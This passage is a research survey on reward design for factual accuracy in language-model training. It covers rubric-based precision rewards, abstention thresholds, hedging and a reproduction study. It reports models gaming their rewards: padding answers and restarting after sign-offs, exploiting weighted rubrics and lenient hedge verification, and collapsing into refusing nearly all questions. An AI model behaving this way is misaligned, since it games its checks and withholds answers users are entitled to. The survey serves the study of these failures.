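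A language model first divides the answer into units of about one sentence each and discards greetings and headings. For each rubric item, the grader then marks the units that help satisfy it. Those units split one credit equally, and a unit can collect credit from several items. The grader also sets a threshold for the answer, and a unit counts as necessary if its total credit reaches that threshold.

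Suppose a rubric for a question about coughing has three items: explain how allergies cause a cough, name a suitable medicine, and say when to see a doctor. An answer has five sentences.

| Sentence | Item it helps to satisfy | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Allergies can cause mucus to drip down the throat. | Explanation | 1 |
| Cetirizine may help. | Medicine | 0.5 |
| You could also try loratadine. | Medicine | 0.5 |
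| See a doctor if the cough lasts over eight weeks. | When to see a doctor | 1 |
| Pollen counts are often highest in the morning. | None | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.6, only the first and fourth sentences count as necessary. If every sentence is true, precision is 2/5 = 0.40. Deleting the sentence about loratadine gives the sentence about cetirizine full credit for that item, so three of the remaining four sentences count as necessary and precision rises to 3/4 = 0.75. Sharing the credit thus penalizes repetition, which plain factual precision rewards. It would also penalize an explanation that needs two sentences.

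The grader separately judges whether each unit is correct, and a unit with any error fails. Precision P is the share of units that pass both tests. Recall R is the usual weighted share of satisfied rubric items. The reward is the weighted harmonic mean of P and R, the formula NIST used for definition questions. The parameter β, which sets the weight on recall, is 1 or 1.25 here, whereas NIST used 3 or 5.

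The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the test set of RubricHub-Medical, the collection that supplied the training prompts, and on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. GPT-5.4 did the scoring, and lengths are in characters.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Length | Win rate, RubricHub-Medical | Win rate, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – | – |
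| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7% | 26.8% | 8,736 | 10.6% | 22.1% |
| Overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% | 71.6% |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% | 74.1% |

The paper's abstract compares FORK with a coverage reward whose win rate it gives as 10.6% on RubricHub-Medical and 22.1% on HealthBench. But those two figures are for OnlineRubrics, a method that adds rubric items during training and did better than plain coverage.

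FORK's answers were 2.6 times shorter than the coverage-only model's, but its recall was about three points lower. With β at 1.25, FORK matched the coverage-only model's recall, and its answers were still 2.1 times shorter. On science questions, where rewarding coverage alone did less harm, FORK raised the win rate from 38.6% to 61.5%.

Part of this success reflects how badly the coverage-only model failed. Its average answer was probably close to the 2,000-token limit. In a published example, it signs off with "Stay well!" and then restarts the answer, several times over. A simple length penalty might have prevented much of that, but the comparisons don't include one.

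FORK didn't improve on the base model's factual accuracy. GPT-5.4 rated factual correctness at 4.90 out of 7 for the base model, 3.77 after coverage-only training and 4.81 after FORK. FORK raised completeness from the base model's 4.83 to 5.73 and safety from 5.46 to 6.06. During training, a language model labeled units as correct or not without searching for evidence, so a correct unit in FORK meets a weaker standard than a supported claim.

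### What the ablations show

Simpler changes to the rubric did little. Adding two general items, one requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and the other requiring every claim to be correct, gave a win rate of only 4.3%, probably because nearly every long answer fails such items, so they rarely separate the answers in a GRPO group. Raising the weights of the existing "avoid" items gave 8.5%. Scoring each sentence can reward an answer for having one fewer bad sentence, even if others remain.

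The shared credit also matters. When the grader judged necessity directly, the win rate was 44.0%. In a separate test on 40 answers from the base model, the researchers deleted the sentences that each method marked unnecessary. With shared credit, they could remove 40% of the sentences before recall fell noticeably. With direct judgement, recall declined gradually from the start.

The size of a unit also affects the result. Using whole lines instead of sentences as units increased the average length from 4,312 to 5,775 characters and lowered the win rate from 44.0% to 37.8%. This may be because a model can raise its precision by packing more into each unit. FORK's published answer about a cough includes a sentence of about 70 words that covers tests, prescriptions, humidifiers and cigarette smoke. The rule that one error fails the whole unit limits this strategy only when the extra material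 is wrong.

Rewarding the judge's overall preference produced almost the same win rate as FORK. FORK's advantage was in coverage, with recall five points higher.

These win rates all depend heavily on the judge's instructions. One variant of FORK replaced the necessity and correctness tests with criteria written for each prompt. It won 20.7% of comparisons under the original instructions and 88.6% under another research group's instructions. FORK itself went from 68.0% to 84.8%. The second test didn't include the coverage-only model, so it isn't known whether that model's long answers would still have lost. No human evaluators compared the answers.

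### Why a harmonic mean resists trade-offs

FORK could have averaged precision and recall instead. To show the difference, the table compares three answers on a hypothetical rubric with ten equally weighted items, each needing one sentence.

| Answer | Sentences | Necessary and correct | Precision | Recall | Average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
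| Balanced | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Padded | 40 | 10 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.40 |

The average hardly distinguishes the three and slightly favours the padded answer. The harmonic mean clearly favours the balanced one.

If the reward is the simple average of precision and recall, a point of either is always worth the same, so a model can improve whichever is easier. If the reward is their harmonic mean, a small gain in recall (R) is worth (P/R)² times an equal gain in precision (P). The base model started with 46.6% precision and 22.6% recall, so a point of recall was worth about four points of precision. This ratio falls toward 1 as recall approaches precision. Adding the weight β, as in the F_β score, multiplies the ratio by β².

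The experiment fits this account. Training on the average produced a precision of 55.3% and a recall of 26.2%, compared with 53.2% and 32.5% for the harmonic mean. The model trained on the average had cut sentences, which was easier. Increasing β to put more weight on recall helped only up to a point. At a β of 2, precision fell to 43.6% and recall was no higher than at a β of 1.25.

KLCF improved both measures with a weighted sum, so a harmonic mean isn't essential. But Li and colleagues had to find weights that worked. Setting the weight on checklist recall to zero cut recall on LongWiki, a test based on Wikipedia articles, from 68.1% to 43.4%.

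The harmonic mean also doesn't prevent trade-offs inside the rubric, because recall is a weighted sum. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that an answer can miss a critical item and recover the lost reward by satisfying easier ones. Suppose a warning to call an ambulance has a weight of 5 and five routine items have a weight of 1 each. An answer with only the warning has the same recall as an answer with only the five routine items. The paper describes an alternative in which items are grouped and an answer earns credit for a group only if it satisfies every item in it.

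### Useful content that nobody listed

FORK's necessity test depends on the rubric being complete. Suppose eight of an answer's ten sentences are necessary and correct, and its recall is 0.50, for an F1 of 0.62. The model then adds an accurate warning about a drug interaction that the rubric's author didn't think of. No rubric item credits the warning, so precision falls from 8/10 to 8/11 and F1 falls to 0.59, just as they would if the added sentence were false.

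KLCF and the clinical-note reward avoid this problem because they use their lists only to measure recall, not to decide whether an extra claim is acceptable. KLCF's truthfulness model scores every claim, listed or not. Jhaveri and colleagues check the note against the conversation itself, so a fact that GPT-4o left off its list still counts as precise. But neither method penalizes true filler directly. KLCF relies on a length penalty, and the Amal Clooney answer suggests that this isn't always enough. Penalizing filler directly would require some judgement of which claims are necessary, and the reward would then also penalize any useful claim wrongly judged unnecessary.

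The published tests don't show how often that happens. The grader classed 51% of the base model's sentences as unnecessary, and deleting most of them hardly changed recall. But recall counts only what the rubric lists, so deleting useful sentences that the rubric didn't cover would not have lowered it. The judge's ratings for completeness and safety are more reassuring, because they didn't use the rubric and both rose.

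One response is to repair defects in the rubric before training begins, as *RubricArmor* (2026) does. Its survey of related work describes Rubric Dropout, which randomly removes some items at every training step so that the model is never scored against the same rubric twice. This makes a fixed rubric harder to exploit but doesn't add missing items.

NIST's old category of optional facts, which offset the length they added but didn't raise recall, might also help. FORK could include similar optional items with very low weight. They would barely affect recall, but the sentences that satisfied them would count as necessary, because necessity credit doesn't depend on an item's weight. Too many optional items would allow filler again, and someone would still have to think of the drug interaction to include it as an item.

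## How should a reward treat abstaining, hedging and vaguer wording?

A checklist can specify which facts a model should include, but the model won't know all of them. When it doubts a fact, it can state it anyway, leave it out, mark it as uncertain, or say something less exact, such as a decade instead of a date. Under any reward, one of these choices scores higher than the others, whether or not the developers intended it.

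### The threshold behind "I don't know"

Suppose a model earns r points for a right answer, n for abstaining and w for a wrong answer. If its answer has probability p of being right, answering earns pr + (1 − p)w on average. This is more than n when

p > (n − w)/(r − w)

Any score for abstaining therefore sets a confidence threshold. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose choosing the threshold first. The prompt tells the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses t/(1 − t). Putting these values into the formula gives a threshold of t.

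The table compares this scheme with ordinary grading, the short-answer reward from *Enhancing Reliability*, and two training methods from 2025, TruthRL and KnowRL.

| Reward | Right | Abstain | Wrong | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grading | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Enhancing Reliability* | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| TruthRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.50 |
| KnowRL | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.67 |
| Kalai and colleagues, t = 0.75 | 1 | 0 | −3 | 0.75 |
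| Kalai and colleagues, t = 0.9 | 1 | 0 | −9 | 0.90 |

(The paper gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 sets the threshold at two-thirds, the same as KnowRL's.)

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers simply as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Under this kind of grading, a guess always scores at least as well as abstaining, so a model trained to abstain will look worse on most of these benchmarks.

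The threshold also determines when refusing everything is the best policy. If a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, which leaves the threshold unchanged, the average score is

share of questions answered × (accuracy on those questions − t)

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses this identity to point out that a score is positive only if accuracy exceeds the threshold, while refusing every question scores 0. A model that would answer 3% of a hard quiz correctly, and can't distinguish those answers from the wrong ones, should therefore refuse every question at a threshold of 0.5.

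### The same rule for single claims

Leaving a claim out of a long answer is a small abstention. The point-counting reward gives zero for an omission, so with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for each unsupported claim, adding a claim raises the expected reward only if its probability of being supported is above t. Factual precision has no fixed threshold, because adding a claim raises expected precision only if the claim is more likely to be supported than the answer's other claims are on average.

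A request for an answer that is "75% reliable" could mean that each claim must have at least a 75% chance of being correct, or only that three-quarters of the answer should be correct. The first requirement is much stricter. Under it, the model writing about the chemist keeps four of its six claims, with an expected precision of 0.908. Under the second, it can keep all six, with an expected precision of 0.772, including a date of death that has a 40% chance of being correct. Filler makes the difference larger because it allows more doubtful claims under the second requirement.

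### What models learn from the payment

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining while keeping the rewards for correct and wrong answers at 1 and −1. They trained two small models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option.

| Payment for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: right | Granite: wrong | Granite: abstained | Qwen: right | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstained |
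|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78.0% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

Granite went from almost always answering to almost never answering over a small range of rewards for abstaining. The formula explains much of this change. Before training, Granite got about 47% of the questions right. A model with that accuracy that cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones should answer every question at a threshold of 0.375 and none at 0.5.

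Granite had some ability to tell which answers to keep, because when refusing earned 0 points, it was right on 71% of the questions it still attempted. But using that ability added little reward. When refusing earned 0.3 points, Granite got 0.30 points per question by refusing everything, and would have got about 0.32 with the more selective behaviour it had learnt when refusing earned 0. A user, however, would have lost every right answer. Qwen started with higher accuracy and was better at telling which answers to keep. The test set had only around 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little.

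A reward for abstaining has no effect if the model never abstains during training. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite originally abstained only 0.03% of the time, and after reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.25, its abstention rate was zero. Another version was first trained on examples in which "I don't know" replaced the answers Granite had got wrong. After reinforcement learning with the same reward, it abstained on 81% of the problems and got only 8.6% right.

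### The abstention trap

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) traced a similar collapse to the groups of responses that GRPO compares. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people typed into Google, with TruthRL's rewards of 1, 0 and −1. In one setting, with 64 examples per update, the model soon refused every question. All responses then earned the same reward, so GRPO had no differences to learn from and learning stopped.

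Suppose a wrong answer scores −1 and a refusal scores 0, and the model writes eight responses to a hard question, of which six are wrong and two are refusals. The average reward is −0.75, so the refusals are 0.75 above average and the wrong answers 0.25 below. The original version of GRPO divides these gaps by the group's standard deviation, which gives +1.73 and −0.58. If a wrong answer scored −9 instead, the gaps and the standard deviation would both be nine times larger, so the results would be the same.

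In a group with only wrong answers and refusals, all rewards that rank refusing above a mistake encourage refusal equally strongly. Gao and colleagues found that most of the groups that could teach the models when to abstain were of this kind. Early in training, before a model gets better at recalling answers, it repeatedly learns that refusing is better than trying to answer.

In Jha and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the size of the reward for refusing mattered a great deal, probably because of the question format. When a model picks one of four options and is right about half the time, most groups that include a refusal also include both right and wrong answers. The size of the reward still matters in groups with all three outcomes.

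KARL makes the reward for refusing depend on the group of responses. Right answers always get 1 and mistakes always get −1. A refusal gets −1 if at least one response in the group is right, and 1 if none is. Training begins with a stage in which half the questions use ordinary grading, so that the model improves its answers before it learns to be very cautious.

This reward has an implied threshold too. While the model still attempts every question, a refusal in a group of eight pays off only if the other seven answers are likely enough to be wrong. Leaving aside the division by the standard deviation, that happens when

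(1 − p)⁷ > p

which is true when p is below about 0.20. KARL therefore asks for much less confidence than TruthRL's 0.50, at least at the start. The table shows the results on Natural Questions.

| Model | Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| | Ordinary grading | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% |
| | TruthRL | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| | KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
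| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| | Ordinary grading | 37.0% | 0% | 63.0% |
| | TruthRL | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |
| | KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% |

KARL gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the untrained models. Whether it is better than TruthRL depends on how harmful mistakes are. With Llama, KARL gives 7.8 percentage points more right answers than TruthRL and 5.2 points more wrong ones, so it is better if a wrong answer does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. With Qwen, it gives 14.4 points more right answers and 19.1 points more wrong ones, so it is better only if a wrong answer does less than about 0.75 times as much harm as a right answer does good. A medical service might reasonably prefer Qwen trained with TruthRL, which refuses 83% of the time.

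TruthRL also made Llama abstain on tasks outside its training. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, Llama's accuracy fell from 64.3% to 53.4% and it refused 28% of the questions. With KARL, its accuracy was 62.5%. The order of the training stages also mattered. When the first stage used ordinary grading for every question, the model stopped abstaining and never started again in the second stage, because it produced no refusals to reward.

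### Putting the threshold in the prompt

A single trained threshold can't suit both a medical service and a quiz game. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried to train one model for all thresholds by stating a random threshold t in each prompt and applying the matching penalty. The model made fewer mistakes overall, but it behaved much the same whatever t was.

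*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to dividing by the standard deviation, which removes the effect of the penalty's size in every group with two outcomes. Its method, RLEC, omits this step. Without it, prompts with high thresholds dominate training, since the penalty is 9 at a threshold of 0.9 and keeps growing as the threshold approaches 1. RLEC therefore scales down the rewards for those prompts as training proceeds. This doesn't change the threshold, because all three rewards for a prompt are multiplied by the same number.

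With these changes, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did adjust how often it abstained to the threshold requested in the prompt. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When He and colleagues restored the division, the abstention rates for different thresholds became nearly identical again.

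RLEC worked worst on obscure facts, which matter most for long factual answers. On SimpleQA Verified, its accuracy fell short of the requested level by an average of 38 percentage points, compared with 39 for a model trained with ordinary grading. With 30-billion-parameter models, RLEC's advantage was at most a fraction of a point. Both RLEC models had negative average scores on this test, so they would have scored higher by refusing every question. A threshold can help only if the model can estimate, at least roughly, whether its answers are correct.

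All these experiments used questions with one short answer, and Gao and colleagues consider their three-way reward less suitable for long answers. Refusing the whole question usually withholds too much when the answer is long. In *Only Say What You Know*, an abstention method used as a baseline lowered Qwen3-8B's average F1@K from 65.6 to 30.2.

### Three ways to score a hedge

A hedge lets the model include a doubtful fact while warning the reader that it may be wrong. Whether the reward encourages hedging depends on how the claim extractor handles a sentence such as "She may have died in 1961." The extractor could drop the claim, treat it as a plain statement that she died in 1961, or keep the hedge and have the verifier assess the hedged claim.

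Published evaluations rarely report which of these happens. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) observe that methods for splitting and checking text often overlook hedging. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, but a hedged date is a checkable fact inside an expression of opinion, so this rule doesn't determine whether the date should be extracted. General disclaimers seem to have little effect on the score, as in the biography of Diego Suarez, but that doesn't show how an extractor treats a hedge on a particular fact.

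The choice greatly affects the score. The table adds the chemist's date of death, which has a 40% chance of being right, to the other five claims.

| What the model writes | What the pipeline does | Expected precision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about her death | – | 0.846 |
| "She died in 1961." | Checks the date | 0.772 |
| "She may have died in 1961." | Drops the claim | 0.846 |
| "She may have died in 1961." | Checks the date | 0.772 |
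| "She may have died in 1961." | Accepts that this is possible | 0.872 |

If the extractor drops hedged claims, a model can add any number of hedged guesses without lowering its precision. A few of these guesses may be useful to a reader, but the reward does not discourage a page of them.

If the verifier checks a hedged date as though the model had asserted it, hedging brings no benefit. Since human raters and reward models tend to penalize expressions of doubt, a model trained on both signals would learn to state the date plainly or leave it out. Either way, the reader is no longer warned to look the answer up.

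The last row is the most dangerous because a hedged falsehood can raise the score. Almost anything may be true, so a verifier that takes the hedge literally will approve the claim.

A better way to check a hedge is to ask whether the stated confidence was appropriate. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows how to build such a reward from the threshold rule. A model that says it is 70% sure is in effect willing to answer at any threshold below 0.7 and would abstain at any threshold above it. Adding up its rewards over all thresholds gives one score for the stated confidence c. With a weight of 1 − t on each threshold, the result is

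c − c²/2 if the claim is right

−c²/2 if it is wrong

The expected score is pc − c²/2, which is highest when c equals p, so the model does best by reporting its true confidence. For the date of death, a flat assertion (c = 1) scores an expected −0.10, omitting the date scores 0, and "I'm about 40% sure" scores an expected 0.08. According to He and colleagues, an existing method called RLCR uses this reward multiplied by two.

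Some problems remain in long answers. Every claim with any chance of being right now adds a little to the total, so a model could list ten possible birth years at 10% each. Giving no weight to thresholds below, say, 0.5 would remove the reward for such guesses. Certain but useless claims still get the highest reward, as they do under point-counting. Most people also hedge in words, not percentages. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme point out that it is unclear how much certainty "likely" or "I guess" expresses, so a verifier would first have to translate the phrase into a number.

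### Removing doubtful claims

A developer can also edit the answer after the model has written it. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) remove uncertain claims until the rest meets a guaranteed error rate. The guarantee comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets a cut-off using examples with known outcomes.

The procedure starts with a set of answers in which someone has labelled every claim true or false and the model has given each one a confidence score. For each answer, the developer notes the lowest confidence cut-off that would remove all the false claims. With 99 such answers and a target of 90%, the developer sorts the cut-offs and uses the 90th smallest. If new prompts resemble the old ones, applying this cut-off to a new answer leaves no false claims at least 90% of the time.

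The loss of detail can be severe because, like the all-or-nothing reward, the guarantee covers the whole answer. The six claims about the chemist have a 16% chance of all being true. If that chance has to be at least 90%, only the first two can stay, which cuts the expected number of supported claims from 4.63 to 1.93. The reader then learns only that she was a Norwegian chemist. The guarantee is also an average over prompts, so it could hold overall even if answers about obscure people often contain false claims, provided that answers about famous people almost never do.

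Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, note that filtering each answer can be slow and make the text less fluent, so they trained a model to do the filtering itself, at a level the user chooses. Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote biographies, GPT-4 split them into claims, and Mistral estimated how likely each claim was to be true. They removed the least certain claims one by one until the biography's FActScore reached a target, then used GPT-4 to join the remaining claims into a paragraph. They then trained Mistral on about 3,300 of these examples, each with a prompt stating the target. The table shows how often biographies of 183 other people met the target.

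| Method | Target 80% | Target 90% | Target 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No target in the prompt | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Target in the prompt, no training | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Target in the prompt, with training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

Asking for higher accuracy helped only after training, and even then at least three-quarters of the biographies missed each target. Oddly, the model met the strictest target, 100%, most often. Perhaps it wrote much less when asked for 100%, since a short answer is more likely to be free of errors.

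Gong and colleagues report the loss of detail only as a curve, on which the trained model states somewhat more facts than the untrained one at the same precision. Their measure of informativeness counts every fact, right or wrong, so it doesn't show how much true information the reader loses. The target also applies to the average across claims, so individual claims can fall below it. In the chemist's biography, a target of 80% would keep five claims, including the one about the medal, which had only a 60% chance of being true.

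### Labelling the reasoning first

*Only Say What You Know* trains a reasoning model to keep doubtful ideas out of its answer while still letting it explore them in its reasoning. The method, calibration-aware generation, starts with the model's own reasoning and answers. VeriScore checks the claims in each reasoning step, and the step is labelled "reliable" if a large enough share of them are supported. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer, keeping what came from reliable steps and removing or softening the rest. The model learns to write both the labels and the revised answer. If it reasons in one step that the chemist was Norwegian and in the next that she died in 1961, and labels only the first step reliable, its answer should give her nationality and either omit or qualify the date.

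In a check of 1,000 examples from *Only Say What You Know*, the rewriting raised factual precision from 67.8% to 79.8%, and 96% of the new answers added no information beyond the original reasoning and answer. Training on such examples raised average F1@K from 65.6 to 69.1 for Qwen3-8B and from 61.5 to 71.8 for Llama-3.1-8B. The labels contributed to the improvement. On biographies, Qwen3-14B rose from 43.5 to 54.7 when trained on the revised answers with labels, but only to 48.1 without them.

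The paper claims that the method preserves informativeness, but the Qwen models' answers became 56% to 63% shorter. Qwen3-8B's average precision was about 60% before training, so if all claims take up similar space, removing only the unsupported ones would have shortened its answers by roughly 40%. The rest of the reduction must have come from supported claims or from text that made no claims. F1@K can miss the loss of supported claims in answers that had more than K of them.

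### A decade instead of a date

Conformal Linguistic Calibration, the method of Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, keeps the doubtful claim but makes it less specific. The model answers the same question 100 times, and a language model groups answers that mean the same thing. The method starts with the most common answer and adds the most similar alternatives to form larger and larger sets. For each set, GPT-4o writes a statement that covers the answers in it and excludes the others. The method then uses questions with known answers to find how large the set must be for the statements to reach a chosen accuracy.

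For example, Llama-3-8B's most common answer for the birthplace of the performer Pepi Litman was Kiev. The next statement gave her birthplace as a major cultural and historical centre in central or eastern Ukraine, and a broader one gave the centre's location only as Ukraine.

On SimpleQA, accuracy on new questions stayed close to the minimum the procedure guaranteed. The paper says that this lets a small model beat GPT-4o, which scored 38.2% there. The comparison is uneven because the researchers changed the grading instructions so that vaguer answers would not lose credit. They also don't measure how much information the rewriting removes.

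Rewording a claim more vaguely can remove almost all of its information. The researchers trained a smaller model to rewrite claims at a requested confidence level and gave it the statement that Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994. At a moderate level, it wrote that he was born in 1994. At a higher level, it wrote that he was born on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate. It left the founding date of the United States unchanged at all three levels shown, so it responded to how well known a fact was.

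A reward based on factual precision would favour the least informative of these statements, since each counts as one claim. To encourage exactness, the reward has to give more credit for claims that rule out more possibilities, as Core's weights do, and also penalize errors. Suppose that, before considering other evidence, a model treats every day in a particular hundred-year period as equally likely to be someone's birth date. The table shows the expected reward for four ways of stating the date, using invented probabilities and the natural logarithm for the weights. A wrong claim receives no credit and incurs the penalty.

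| Wording | Chance of being right | Weight | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact day | 0.35 | 10.5 | **3.03** | 1.73 | 0.43 |
| Year | 0.70 | 4.6 | 2.92 | **2.32** | 1.72 |
| Decade | 0.95 | 2.3 | 2.14 | 2.04 | **1.94** |
| The hundred years | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model should give the exact day when the penalty is small, and only the year, then only the decade, as the penalty grows. It never gains from stating the obvious. But the weight measures how surprising a claim is, and the exact day of a chemist's birth may not be useful to the reader.

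### When a vaguer answer is enough

A vaguer answer is good enough if every possibility it leaves open would lead the person asking to the same conclusion or action. Someone wondering whether the chemist could have worked with Marie Curie needs only the decade of the chemist's birth, but someone looking for her in a parish register needs the year, and someone filling in an official form needs the day. A patient about to take a medicine needs more than "a low dose", even if that is true.

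The best wording also depends on whether the person can check the answer. "Probably May 8, 1994" gives a researcher a specific date to search for, but someone who will act on the answer without checking is safer with "the 1990s." In conversation, a model can begin with the decade and offer the uncertain date if the user wants it. Gong and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people similarly start with their most reliable facts and add less certain ones when asked.

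Neither *Factuality on Demand* nor Conformal Linguistic Calibration accounts for the purpose of the question. Both adjust the answer to a level of certainty, so they would treat the parish register and the official form alike. A checklist could account for purpose by specifying how exact each fact has to be. For the question about Marie Curie, an item could require just the decade of her birth, so a model that knew only the decade would get full credit without guessing the day.

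## Do the published gains survive independent testing?

Researchers usually test their own new methods and choose the model, questions and metric, so it is hard to tell how much of a gain comes from the reward and how much from the setup. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues, from the company Factiverse and three universities, published what they describe as the first independent reproduction of five factuality methods: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FAITH and the three-term reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, which the study calls FactGRPO.

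The team first rebuilt each method in its original setup, then used all five to train the same 8-billion-parameter model and tested the results on the same questions. It did not fully reproduce any method's published results, and no method produced a substantial gain on the shared questions. However, some of the training runs were much shorter than the originals, so the study is better evidence about how the scores behave than about what the methods can achieve.

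### Each method in its own setup

| Method | Measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Precision on biographies, compared with preference training alone | +5.6 points | +2.6 points |
| | Win rate against preference training alone | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign | F1@100, released Llama 3 8B model | +7.3 | +2.7 |
| | F1@100, retrained Gemma 2B | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL | SimpleQA accuracy without refusals, released model | 1.9% to 4.6% | 2.0% to 5.7% |
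| FactGRPO | Precision on biographies | 25.9% to 47.1% | 35.8% to 36.9% |
| | Precision on AlpacaFact | 60.2% to 79.7% | 61.9% to 64.7% |
| FAITH | Accuracy on "known" questions, gain from reinforcement learning | +1.2 points | +0.3 points |

In Amatya and colleagues' replication of FLAME, the factuality gain over preference training was less than half the published size. They count the result as reproduced because their version scored 54.2% on biographies, above the published 47.9%. But the model trained only by imitation also scored higher in their setup, at 53.9% compared with 44.7% in the original, so the gain over preference training is a fairer comparison.

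*FLAME* also claims to maintain the model's ability to follow instructions, but the team did not reproduce that result. They had to replace reward models that the developers never released and a judge that OpenAI had retired, so these substitutes may partly explain the low win rate.

The released FactAlign model is the clearest success. On 190 prompts, supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4 per answer and unsupported ones fell from 14.7 to 12.0. We learn less from the failed retraining, because the team left out the general preference data. Huang and Chen had already found that their method doesn't improve F1@100 without that data.

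KnowRL's published gain also reproduced, but it is misleading because the score leaves out refusals. The released model declined 93% of 500 SimpleQA questions, up from 10% before training. Its score rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, even though its correct answers fell from nine in 449 attempts to two in 35.

When the team trained KnowRL themselves, four of five runs produced a model that refused 97% to 100% of questions, because the reward favours refusing whenever an answer has less than a two-thirds chance of being right. The model from the fifth run refused only 0.2% of questions. That run began with a cold start, a preliminary stage of imitation, and used the learning rate in the paper, which is a tenth of the one in the released code.

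Amatya and colleagues count the fifth run as reproducing KnowRL's stability. Its average reward was about −0.64, while even a badly formatted refusal should earn at least 0, so the model would have scored higher by refusing everything. It probably avoided the collapse because it almost never tried refusing, rather than because it had learnt when to refuse.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports a similar collapse in models that search for their answers. Without a cold start, a reward of 0.05 for refusing led the model to refuse 99.9% of the time. The same kind of training with no reward for refusing produced a model that answered 63.6% of the questions correctly.

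The FactGRPO run lasted 400 steps, about 11% of the original training. Precision rose slightly, the number of supported claims fell on both tests, and the average reward hardly changed. The result neither confirms nor refutes the published gain.

### How FAITH works

In *FAITH*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to make a model's answers reflect what it knows. The model answers each training question six times. A question counts as known if at least one answer is right, and the model counts as "honest" if all six answers mean the same thing. The two tests give four possible labels, which go into the prompt in words.

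The model then learns to imitate the reference answers. The next stage is reinforcement learning with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, plus a bonus or penalty between +2 and −2 that depends on the label. Finally, another model revises the answer using passages from Wikipedia.

The full system raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on known questions by an average of 10.0 points over ordinary imitation. About 8.2 of those points came from including the labels during imitation. PPO added 1.2 and the revision step 0.6, so the reward contributed little even in the published results.

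The printed formula suggests why. The bonus depends only on the question's label, so it can't favour one answer to that question over another. A refusal doesn't match the reference answer, so it earns no more than a wrong answer. When Amatya and colleagues retrained FAITH, the model almost never refused, although they classed 17% to 56% of the questions in each test as unknown.

Because the reference answers are short, the average biography shrank from 274 words to 3 after imitation and stayed at 3 after PPO. Dong and colleagues define their task as giving short answers, so a biography isn't a fair test of FAITH. Amatya and colleagues include it because the FAITH paper presents the method as a general way to improve factuality.

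### One model and the same questions

For the shared tests, the team used each method to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with adapters, small sets of added weights that leave the original ones unchanged. The short questions came from SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. The long answers were biographies and replies to AlpacaFact requests. The last two biography columns below give credit only for supported claims that a language model also judged relevant.

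| Model | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: precision | Biographies: precision, relevant only | Biographies: F1@20, relevant only | SimpleQA: right | SimpleQA: declined | TruthfulQA: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 | 3.4% | 81.2% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 | 3.2% | 85.1% | 42.4% |
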